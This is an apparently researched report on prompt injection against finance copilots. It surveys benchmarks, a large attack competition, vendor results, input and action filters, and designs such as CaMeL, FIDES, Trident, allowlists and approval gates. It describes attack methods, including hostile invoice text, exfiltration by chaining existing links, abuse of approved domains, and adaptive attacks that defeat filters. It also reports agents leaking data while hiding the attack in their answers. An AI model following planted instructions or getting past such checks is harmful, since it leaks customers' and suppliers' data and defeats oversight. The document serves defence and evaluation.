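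PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) summarises the big banks' position as letting outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. This protects balances better than records, because a personal agent that can read a bank statement and send email can leak the statement through an email account the bank doesn't control. An agent in an account doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker is present. The customer may have given it access, and the bank may object only because its terms forbid this.

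### Short tests and long ledgers

None of these tests measured how results change as an agent's context fills up. FinVault stopped each conversation after ten turns. Llama Guard 4 used an average of about 720 tokens to check a case, which suggests the conversations were short, although that count may leave out the results of tool calls. By comparison, the pump company's supplier ledger alone would take 240,000 tokens. FraudBench has a large policy library, but an agent searches it for a few documents rather than loading it all.

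Applying the published rates to a full context window would be guesswork, because the effect of length varied widely between models in the jailbreak studies, and LongPIBench used long documents but no tools. A ledger of real bank details might also affect an agent differently from the fiction and random tokens that researchers have used as padding.

A useful test would give an agent the same payment tasks at, say, 5,000, 50,000 and 500,000 tokens, with a working email tool and hostile text in some of the invoices. It would include harmless tasks at each length and count how many suppliers' records left the company. Financial benchmarks may keep their inputs short partly because long ones are expensive to run. At 500,000 tokens each, FinVault's 856 attacks would use 428 million tokens per model, even if every attack took a single turn.

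## What model training and injection filters achieve

A company that buys a copilot relies first on two protections that others built. The developer has trained the model to ignore planted instructions, and filters check what the model reads or is about to do. In some tests these protections cut the success rate of attacks by a factor of ten or more, but they do much less against an attacker who can keep trying.

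### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers teach a model to rank system instructions, the user's request and tool results by training it on examples in which these sources conflict. For example, a clerk might ask the model to check the week's invoices, one of which contains an instruction to forward the supplier list. The model writes several responses, and training makes it more likely to finish the check and ignore the instruction, and less likely to forward the list.

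Invoices also contain instructions that an accounts-payable team should act on, such as a request to quote a reference number. A model that learned only to disregard documents would be useless for this work, so the training examples must also include harmless instructions. Sometimes the clerk authorises a document's instructions by asking the copilot to follow an attached checklist.

Training produces only a tendency, because the model has to judge the source of a text itself. Ye and colleagues showed that it can mistake text that sounds like a user's for text the user wrote.

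Developers also train models to invent attacks, because people can't write enough of them. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained its attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with one another.

### Screening inputs and screening actions

A filter is usually a separate model, called a classifier, that gives each text a score. Depending on the score, the software may block the text or ask a person. Input filters, such as the detectors that did badly on long documents, have to recognise an attack from its wording.

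An action filter reads the copilot's proposed tool call alongside the user's request. It can assess whether emailing 4,000 suppliers' bank details to a new address is relevant to checking this week's invoices. The attack's wording matters less with this approach, but the filter needs a model that can interpret the user's task, and such a model costs more to run at every step.

*FINHARNESS* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of filter on attacks from FinVault, using two from LlamaFirewall, an open-source security package. The input filter, Prompt Guard 2, flagged none of the 311 steps at which the agent used a tool, although the same product had flagged up to 95% of harmless documents in LongPIBench. Jia and colleagues explain that it looks for typical injection phrases, whereas FinVault's attackers impersonate officials and invent documents. The action filter flagged 158 of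 the 311 steps, but also 80 of 416 steps in legitimate cases, so about one in five ordinary steps would have gone to a person for review.

### A competition with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

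Each of the 41 scenarios began after a user had made an ordinary request and the agent had called some tools. The latest tool result contained a gap where the attacker could insert text. The harmful action resembled the user's task. In one scenario, the attacker's goal was to make an agent that was sorting a mailbox mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

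These conditions favoured the attacker. Participants could read the whole conversation, knew exactly which tool call would count as a success, and could watch the agent's response before trying again. Someone who sends an invoice to the pump company can see none of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks.

I think that goes too far, because the rates average over everyone who took part, and a skilled attacker should beat the average. An attempt also counted as a success only if the participant submitted it for judging. However, the organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, and in a later test one model, Kimi K2, resisted somewhat better with reasoning on.

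The attacks also had to stay hidden. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's final answer gave the attack away. Concealment matters less in a leak than in an attack that must trick the user into accepting a bad result, because the agent can't retrieve a ledger it has already emailed, even if it admits to sending it.

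For leaks, the share of attempts in which the agent took the harmful action is a better guide than the published rate, which counts only the attacks that also stayed hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and 53% of those attacks stayed hidden, which gives the published 8.5%. On Opus 4.5, 24% stayed hidden, so the published rate of 0.5% implies that the model took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

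### Model family and capability

More capable models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. As groups, the Claude and GPT models resisted attacks best. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

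Across all 13 models, the correlation between GPQA score and attack success was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, that result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so more capable models may still resist attacks better. The same may be true within a model family, since attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5, the smallest.

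Training a model specifically to resist prompt injection didn't guarantee that it would. SecAlign 70B's smaller fine-tuned relative failed on every paper and CV in LongPIBench. Dziemian and colleagues group SecAlign 70B with the open models, which were generally less robust than Claude and GPT.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called tools, as a finance copilot does, compared with 3.1% against agents that operated a screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

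### What developers report

Developers publish their own injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a model's pre-release tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on injection in Claude Fable 5.2's card, and that section is a good starting point for buyers of the model. The figures below are for earlier Claude models and for GPT models that precede GPT-6.2 Astra.

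The browser and Gray Swan results come from The Decoder, the coding result from Digital Applied (2026), and the GPT-5.6 figure from TechRepublic. The GPT-6 figure, from *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), is the share of attacks that the model did not resist.

| Model | What the test allowed the attacker | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Attacks on a browser agent in 129 scenarios | 0% |
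| Claude Opus 5 | Up to 15 attempts, on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 2.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same Gray Swan benchmark | 2.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on a coding agent, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Instructions hidden in content that the agent processes | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

We can't use these rows to rank the developers, because the attackers, the tasks and the number of tries all differ. Even within one test, small gaps mean little. For example, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, yet it scored 2.6% on the Gray Swan benchmark, slightly better than Fable 5. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, but the true success rate on similar scenarios could still be about 2%.

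OpenAI also reports a much lower rate for direct injection, 0.05% on GPT-5.6 Sol. It uses that term for a user who tries to override higher-priority instructions, so the figure doesn't apply to the hostile invoice. TechRepublic points out that neither percentage is the probability of a breach in real use.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on the Carbon version of Gemini 4 in a benchmark of long office tasks that includes data theft. PromptArmor is a security vendor, and these successes don't show how often such attacks work.

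Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in the card, but that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

Anthropic's browser tests also give a rough idea of how much training and added safeguards each contribute:

| Model | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
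|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.7% | 0% |

*Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that safeguards cut the attack success rate on Opus 4.6 to less than a tenth. Attacks succeeded less often on Mythos Preview without safeguards than on Opus 4.6 with them, so using a better model made more difference than adding safeguards to a weak one. No attacks succeeded on Mythos Preview with safeguards, but this adds little evidence about the safeguards because only one of 148 attacks had worked without them.

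### What 200 attempts can do

The lowest attack success rate in the competition was 0.5% per attempt. An attacker could send 200 emails at almost no cost, and if each were an independent attempt at that rate, the chance of at least one success would be 63%, the same as for 100 attempts at 1%.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because some targets are harder than others and repeating a failed attack on a hard target gains little. Suppose an attack never works on the copilots at nine companies in ten, but works 5% of the time on the copilot at the tenth. The average success rate is still 0.5%. But if an attacker makes 200 attempts at each company, the attack works at least once at about 10% of them, instead of the 63% expected if every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance.

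Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 show this effect. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% after 200 attempts. If attempts were independent, it would have passed that level by the eighth. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was 57.1%, which is still far too high for a copilot with access to bank details.

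The competition results suggest the same. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 of those scenarios should have been breached at least once, but only 13 were. Participants could choose where to spend their attempts, which may explain part of the gap.

Dependence between attempts can also favour the attacker, who may learn from each failure and reuse whatever works. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of successful attacks against the same models. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The 0.5% average is therefore a poor guide to the next attempt once an attacker has a working attack.

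The best attacks also worked on other models. The 44 sampled attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, while those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker could therefore test emails on their own copilot and send the pump company only one that worked, so the company would see no failed attempts to warn it.

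### FinHarness, a set of checks for finance agents

Jia and colleagues built FinHarness, which checks a finance agent at every step. Fixed rules score each user message and each proposed tool call from 0 to 1. For example, a message scores high if it cites an approval code that nobody issued, and a tool call scores high if it changes something important without an earlier check. The step's risk is the higher of the two scores.

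The software then adds up the scores of the last five steps. If the total is above 1.0, GPT-4o, the stronger model, reviews the proposed action. Otherwise the cheaper GPT-4o-mini does. Five steps that score 0.22 each look harmless individually, but their total is 1.10, so GPT-4o reviews the fifth. The reviewing model can approve or block the action. If its verdict is uncertain, it passes the evidence to the agent, which can refuse, change its plan, ask a person or carry on.

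Jia and colleagues tested this on 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests from FinVault, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. They also adapted two earlier guards, GuardAgent and InferAct, for comparison:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance instructions only | 38.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o reviews every step | 17.8% | 36.4% |
| FinHarness | 15.0% | 39.3% |
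| FinHarness, always with GPT-4o | 8.4% | 37.4% |
| LlamaFirewall, blocking every flagged case | 5.6% | 26.2% |
| GuardAgent, adapted | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| InferAct, adapted | 0.9% | 8.4% |

FinHarness cut successful attacks from 41 to 16 and reduced approvals of legitimate requests by only two. However, the unprotected agent had approved just 44 of the 107 legitimate requests, too few for a finance team to keep using it. The test doesn't show how many legitimate requests the checks would block if the agent otherwise approved nearly all of them.

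The routing mainly saves money. The results for FinHarness and the simpler arrangement in which GPT-4o reviews every step differ by three cases, a gap that could easily be chance. Sending every step of FinHarness to GPT-4o lowered the attack rate to 8.4% but took 646 calls to that model instead of 138.

GuardAgent and InferAct stopped nearly every attack, but each approved only nine of 107 legitimate requests. A vendor could make them look like the best products in the table by quoting only their attack success rates.

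On FinVault's larger set of 856 attacks, 20.1% succeeded against FinHarness and 24.1% succeeded when GPT-4o-mini alone reviewed every step. FinHarness did worse on the bluntest injections, letting through six of 24, while GPT-4o-mini alone let through two. Of the 24 attacks that tried to extract information, the type closest to a leak, one got past FinHarness and none got past GPT-4o-mini alone.

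Checking before the tool runs also matters, because afterwards the agent has already sent the email. A version that checked afterwards approved more of the legitimate requests (46.7%) but let through 19.6% of attacks.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Most of these tests use attacks written before the defence existed or without knowledge of how it works. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack until it succeeds. The attacker changes the text until its score drops below a filter's threshold, or looks for wording unlike anything in a trained model's training examples.

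Dziemian and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025) for the finding that adaptive attacks easily bypass defences that had reported an attack success rate of 0%. The MINE filter held up better, but it also let through more attacks once the attacker knew how it worked.

FinHarness has not been tested this way. Its rules, five-step window and threshold are fixed, and Jia and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to an attacker who knows these settings. A company could slow an attacker down by keeping its own settings secret, but anyone who can observe enough responses may be able to infer them.

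In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. It compared prompt injection to scams, which people keep adapting as their targets learn to recognise them. The Opus 5 browser result makes OpenAI's prediction seem less certain, though attacks have succeeded in some of Anthropic's other injection tests of the same model and its successors.

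Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their competition every quarter with new scenarios, because a fixed set of attacks goes out of date quickly. They argue that better training won't be enough on its own, and that companies should restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from deciding its next action.

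## What limiting access and outbound channels achieves

Training and filters make the copilot less likely to follow a planted instruction. A company can also plan for the ones it still follows by limiting which records the copilot can reach and where it can send them. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold however persuasive the planted text is.

### Fewer records within reach

Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. An agent handling this week's invoices, for example, would get the records of the 90 suppliers involved, not all 4,000.

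The company could start by giving the copilot its own login that can read the supplier table but not payroll or bank statements. A successful attack would then expose fewer records, even if the finance director were using the copilot.

The ledger software could return only one supplier's row per invoice. The software should choose the supplier itself, for example by matching the sender address recorded by the mail server to the ledger. If the model chose, a planted instruction could make it request a different supplier's row each time.

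The table assumes, for illustration, that 2% of hostile invoices succeed:

| What the copilot can query | Records exposed by one successful attack | Average loss per hostile invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The whole ledger | 4,000 | 80 records |
| The 90 suppliers with invoices this week | 90 | 1.8 records |
| One supplier per invoice, with a fresh context each time | 1 | 0.02 records |

A filter that stopped nine in ten attacks but left the whole ledger open would cut the average loss from 80 records to 8. Restricting the copilot to this week's suppliers cuts it to 1.8 without stopping any attacks. The last row requires a fresh context for each invoice, because records would otherwise build up over the session and the final invoice could expose all 90.

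Limiting which fields the copilot can read can reduce the loss further. The copilot doesn't need to see the ledger's account numbers to check an invoice. A tool could take the account number on the invoice and return only "match" or "no match". This would keep the ledger's bank details out of the context, though the context would still contain those printed on the invoices. Field limits can also keep out hostile text, such as the transaction description in Blue41's bank test.

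Someone has to set these limits for each kind of task, because a clerk who asks about the ten largest suppliers tomorrow will need different access. Researchers have therefore built systems that set the limits automatically, based on the request or on labels attached to the data.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025, develops Willison's earlier idea of dividing an agent between two models. The privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted documents. The quarantined model reads them but can't call tools. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the design, which would handle the clerk's request like this:

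1. The privileged model receives the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short Python program. For each invoice, the program will extract the account number, compare it with the ledger, and email the supplier if the two differ.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. It gives each invoice to the quarantined model, which returns the account number.
3. The interpreter stores that number with a record of where it came from. Anything the program computes from the number inherits the record.
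4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the company's rules. One rule might forbid sending ledger data to an address that came from an invoice.

An instruction to email the supplier list reaches only the quarantined model. The instruction can corrupt the account number that this model returns, but it can't add a step to the program. The rules in the fourth step are still necessary, because if the program took the supplier's email address from the invoice, an attacker could redirect the message without changing the program.

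Untrusted text can also influence which of the planned steps the program takes. Researchers call this branch steering. For instance, a false account number triggers an email to the supplier. The clerk intended this, but untrusted text could steer a badly designed program into a harmful step.

CaMeL's protection can fail when a company divides a job among several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and put a hostile instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent included a summary of the database in its message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message, including the planted instruction, as its user's request and emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, sends data between agents separately from instructions, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the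 data.

The interpreter is also known to miss some indirect dependencies, so a value may stay recorded as "trusted" even though an untrusted condition affected it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

### FIDES: labels that block forbidden flows

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and uses them to decide where the data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents in a system called FIDES. Each piece of data has an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can list the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every part may read it.

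The software checks these labels before a tool runs. One rule permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision and its details are based on trusted data. Another permits a message only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

Suppose the pump company lets its accounts-payable team and supplier A read A's row, and the team and supplier B read B's. The permitted readers of a message containing both rows are

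{team, A} ∩ {team, B} = {team}

The copilot can therefore email supplier A's details to A, but the software blocks any message to A that includes supplier B's details and any message that sends ledger data to a stranger. The rule protects the other suppliers even when the attacker is a genuine supplier or has broken into a supplier's mailbox.

With labels, however, reading a single invoice makes the planning model's whole context untrusted, and the first rule then blocks every later consequential action. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text in a variable. The planning model sees only the variable's name, which it can pass to a tool or a quarantined model. It can open the variable if necessary, but its context then becomes untrusted.

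The labels don't cover everything an outsider could infer from the agent's actions. If the copilot emails only suppliers whose details differ, any supplier it emails learns that the ledger holds a different number. That reveals little here, but Costa and colleagues warn that an observer could learn limited information from a sequence of tool calls.

### What the protection costs on AgentDojo

Most results for these systems come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. It places hostile text inside realistic emails and files, and combines user tasks with attackers' goals in more than 900 ways (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). After each run, code checks whether the agent sent the email or moved the money.

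Costa and colleagues ran FIDES on GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against a basic agent with no label checks and none with the checks. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was real. In some of the cases they rejected, the software had blocked the action or the rules permitted it.

The cost appeared in the share of tasks that agents completed when nobody was attacking:

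| Tasks | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Average completion, weighted by the number of tasks in each group, fell from about 82% for the basic agent without checks to 52% for FIDES. The number of completed banking tasks fell by nearly half. In seven of the 16 banking tasks, the right action depends on what the agent reads, and several involve opening a file and following its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. Other failures came from the planning model's mistakes, so a better model helps. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

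*Trident* (2026), which introduces a competing system, reports AgentDojo results for CaMeL. On GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 34.1% to zero, but completed tasks fell from 82.5% to 42.3%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, completed tasks fell from 86.6% to 46.4%, and no attacks succeeded with or without CaMeL. AgentDojo's attacks have become too weak to show CaMeL's security benefit on that model. The undefended model is still vulnerable, since 12.9% of attacks on it succeeded in *Trident*'s harder benchmark.

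CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, where CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points on the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, CaMeL cut average attack success from 12.9% to 0.2%, and multi-CaMeL cut it to zero. However, the researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about data in tool calls. A finance team would need those rules to prevent leaks, and they would probably block some legitimate work too.

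*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that these comparisons may exaggerate how many completed tasks a company loses by adding defences, because many companies wouldn't let an undefended agent take consequential actions without a person's approval. With no one available to give approval, a basic agent on o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, the paper's successor to FIDES, completed 59.1%, because it gives the planning model the labels and rules so that the model can plan around them. This comparison is fair for a company that would otherwise review every email and payment, but a company that would have let the agent work alone still loses completed tasks.

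### When the document decides the next step

The main objection to fixed plans is that some jobs can't be planned before the agent reads the documents. Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) that even a harmless error, such as a missing piece of software, can break a plan that can't change. A clerk might also ask the copilot to deal with whatever a supplier's email requests. The copilot can't know which tools it needs until it has read the email, and an attacker may have written part of that email.

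*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds this limitation in 34 of the 41 defences it reviews, which can't handle tasks in which the user hands some decisions to another source. AgentDojo contains few such tasks. Xiang and colleagues count six of 97 that require a new plan or new permissions. The classification by Costa and colleagues gives 20, as it includes any task where the planner must see a result.

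*Trident* tests the objection with ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, of which 43 leave part of the plan to the content. This table gives the results under attack on GPT-4.1. In the rows marked "approved", the testers granted every request for permission, including the attacker's:

| System | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attack success | ReplanInject: tasks completed | ReplanInject: attack success |
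|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 56.9% | 34.1% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 46.4% | 0% | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES | 26.8% | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| FIDES, approved | 46.0% | 3.1% | 36.6% | 6.5% |
| Trident, approved | 64.0% | 0.1% | 54.2% | 4.1% |

CaMeL and FIDES remained secure on ReplanInject but completed little of their assigned work. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs, its rules blocked a tool call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data.

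Costa and colleagues would let the planning model receive a yes-or-no answer, or a choice from a short fixed list, about text it can't read. Such an answer is too limited to contain a planted instruction. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) argues that many tasks only seem to need a new plan, because the planner can write checks and alternative steps in advance. The paper still identifies dependence on data as the main limit on what a secure agent can do.

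Trident takes the idea of restricted answers furthest. One model plans, a second reads untrusted text, and a third writes the security rules from the user's request before the agent opens any documents. A rule can leave a value to be filled in later. One example permits a single payment of up to $5,000 to an account that must come from the company's own vendor records. An email can then influence which vendor gets paid, but it can't supply the account number.

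The model that writes the rules must not read the documents. In Progent, another defence in the same tests, a model revises the rules as tool results arrive, so text planted in those results can lead the model to loosen the rules. When the testers approved every revision, 7.0% to 41.8% of ReplanInject attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

Trident also measures how much the untrusted text can influence the plan. A choice among *k* possible answers counts as log₂ *k* bits, so a yes-or-no answer counts as one bit. An administrator limits such answers to β bits and feedback, such as whether a call failed, to σ bits. An attacker can then cause at most 2^(β+σ) different sequences of visible actions, if everything else is fixed.

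That limit is mathematically sound but often too loose to be useful. The median ReplanInject run used at least 19 bits for answers and 5 for feedback, and 24 bits allow nearly 17 million sequences. Identifying one of the pump company's 4,000 suppliers takes about 12 bits, so a batch of 90 invoices would need more than 1,000 bits. In the main tests, the budgets were too high to stop anything. *Trident* credits its results to the hidden text, the rules and user review.

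The guarantee also covers which actions the agent takes, but not the confidentiality of the data. To prevent leaks, a company using Trident would still need its own rules about who may receive which records.

The objection hardly applies to the clerk's request. Before it opens the first PDF, the copilot can plan to compare every invoice with the ledger and write to the supplier where they differ. The company could use a fixed plan for this weekly check and disable the ledger and email tools for open-ended requests.

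### Limits on where data can go

A recipient allowlist is a list of the only addresses an agent may write to. The pump company could build one into the email tool by having the tool accept a supplier number and look up the address in the ledger. A planted instruction could then no longer make the agent send records to an address outside the ledger.

With 4,000 suppliers on the list, an attacker might control one of their mailboxes. The company could go further and let the copilot choose only the supplier and the invoice number, while the software fills in a standard message asking the supplier to call. The copilot could no longer write a helpful explanation, but the message would have almost no room for stolen data.

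The company also has to close channels that send data out without appearing to. The software that displays answers can block outside images and show outside links as plain text. The Copilot flaws showed that the same restriction has to cover fonts, file previews and anything else that contacts a server.

Network restrictions control which servers the agent's tools can contact. Anthropic's web-fetch tool, for example, can't open an address that Claude has composed, according to company documentation that Willison quotes. This blocks the usual attack, in which the model adds stolen data to the end of an address. The tool can still open addresses that are already in the conversation, including links on pages it has fetched.

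In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul had exploited those links. Claude could spell out information by choosing one existing link after another, without composing an address. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way. Each choice among 26 links conveys about 4.7 bits, so six choices would be enough for an eight-digit account number. Anthropic fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

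### Approved services that pass data on

An allowlist of websites usually identifies the company that runs a server, but many customers share that server, and one of them may be the attacker. Willison describes several cases in which an approved site could deliver data to an outsider:

- Superhuman AI, the email assistant, allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. A form could store the data that came with an image request.
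- Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact Anthropic's own programming interface. Researchers showed that it could upload a user's files there to an attacker's account.
- Google's coding tool Antigravity approved, by default, a site that lets anyone record incoming requests.
- Salesforce's list for its Agentforce product still included a domain whose registration had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data.

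The pump company should therefore approve a particular account or function at an outside service wherever it can, rather than the whole domain. If the copilot has to save reports to a file-sharing site, the software could attach the company's login and reject any other. That would have stopped the Cowork attack, which depended on a second account. The company should also recheck its list regularly, because an approved site can add features or change owners.

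### What vendors now restrict

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was part of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. The documentation describes integrity and confidentiality labels that follow data through tool calls, with checks before a sensitive tool runs. It lists the feature as experimental and as an addition to other safety practices. Developers still have to label data correctly, because the checks will let a hostile invoice through if someone marks the accounts-payable mailbox as trusted.

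The Anthropic documentation that Willison quotes recommends using web fetch only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. Developers can also restrict the tool to domains they choose. After the Agentforce flaw, Salesforce corrected its list and added a feature called Trusted URLs, which stops its agent from producing links to domains the customer hasn't approved.

OpenAI offers a blunter option in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which turns off live browsing, agent mode and deep research to prevent data theft (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*). Checking invoices against a ledger doesn't require the web, so the pump company would lose little by removing browsing from its copilot. It would have to restrict the email tool separately.

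Microsoft also announced controls that monitor risky agents and restrict their access (Abdullahi, 2026, *Microsoft's New Security Tools Can Restrict AI Agents That Go Off Track*). These controls could limit the damage from an agent that leaks records repeatedly, but a restriction that starts after the first suspicious email would not stop that email.

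## How an approval gate for sensitive actions works

Even with limits on access and outbound channels, the pump company's copilot needs some risky abilities, such as emailing suppliers about their bank details. The company can put those actions behind an approval gate, where a person allows or rejects each one. This can stop a leak even after the model has followed a planted instruction, if the gate covers the action and the person notices the problem.

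### From a proposed email to a decision

Suppose the copilot finds an invoice whose account number differs from the ledger's and writes a tool call to email the supplier. The email hasn't been sent yet, and the gate has to sit between the tool call and the mail software. If the copilot has another way to send email, such as running code that can reach a mail server, an email could go out without anyone reviewing it.

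A rule then determines whether the action is sensitive. Without one, the company would have to require approval for every action or for none. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that first blocks forbidden actions, then allows low-risk ones automatically, and sends the rest to a person. It classifies actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. Nobody can take back bank details once they have been emailed to a stranger, so a person should review emails before they leave the company.

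The rule should depend on facts that a hostile invoice can't change, such as whether the recipient is in the ledger. Google applies the same principle in Chrome, where a second model checks each action the browser's agent proposes. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that this model receives details of the action but no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly.

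Next, the software halts the action. In the *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) design, it saves the tool call with every value the model filled in and sends a request to the approver. The agent can work on other invoices in the meantime. After approval, the software runs the saved call rather than asking the model to write it again, because a new version might differ, especially if the model had read a hostile invoice before approval.

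The software also needs a rule for when nobody answers an approval request. *ClawGuard* (2026) blocks the call after a time limit and records the event. If the gate approved unanswered requests instead, it would protect the company only when someone was available to review them.

The approver needs to know the sending account, the exact recipient, and the full text and attachments. A description such as "Email a supplier about an invoice" could fit either a routine question or the theft of the whole ledger. The software should build the description from the saved call, because a misled model might describe a theft as routine.

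Finally, the software binds the decision to that exact action. In *ZeroGate* (2026), each approval works only once, and changing the file or the destination requires a new one. Otherwise, the clerk could approve a question to one supplier and the copilot could use that approval to send 4,000 rows to a stranger. In 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, fixed a flaw that let the command on the approval screen differ from the one that ran. Binding is also incomplete if the email links to a shared file, because someone could add records to the file after the approval.

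### An instruction to ask first

The company could instead write "ask me before you send anything" in the copilot's instructions. The copilot would usually show the clerk a draft and wait, just as it would with a gate, but the mail software would send the email whether or not the clerk had agreed. The protection therefore depends on the model remembering and following the instruction, and a planted instruction works by misleading that same model.

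Developers can train a model to ask for confirmation, which is more dependable than instructing it to, but the model still decides when to ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time when it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. For financial transactions, it asked every time. These tests measured how well the agent avoided its own mistakes. In separate tests with hostile content in a visual browser, the model resisted 78% of attempts to steal data already in its context and 67% of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. Those tests left out the product's other defences, but they show why a confirmation rate measured without an attacker can't be relied on during an attack.

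In September 2026, Microsoft's roadmap entry *RM570434* (2026) listed a new switch for Copilot Studio as in development. The switch would make a chosen tool wait for human approval, regardless of the agent's instructions. Microsoft gives sending emails and processing payments as examples of actions it could cover.

### How compaction can remove the instruction

An instruction can also disappear during compaction, when a summary replaces the agent's older context. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the model usually writes this summary itself, and most agent software triggers compaction when the context window is about 90% to 95% full.

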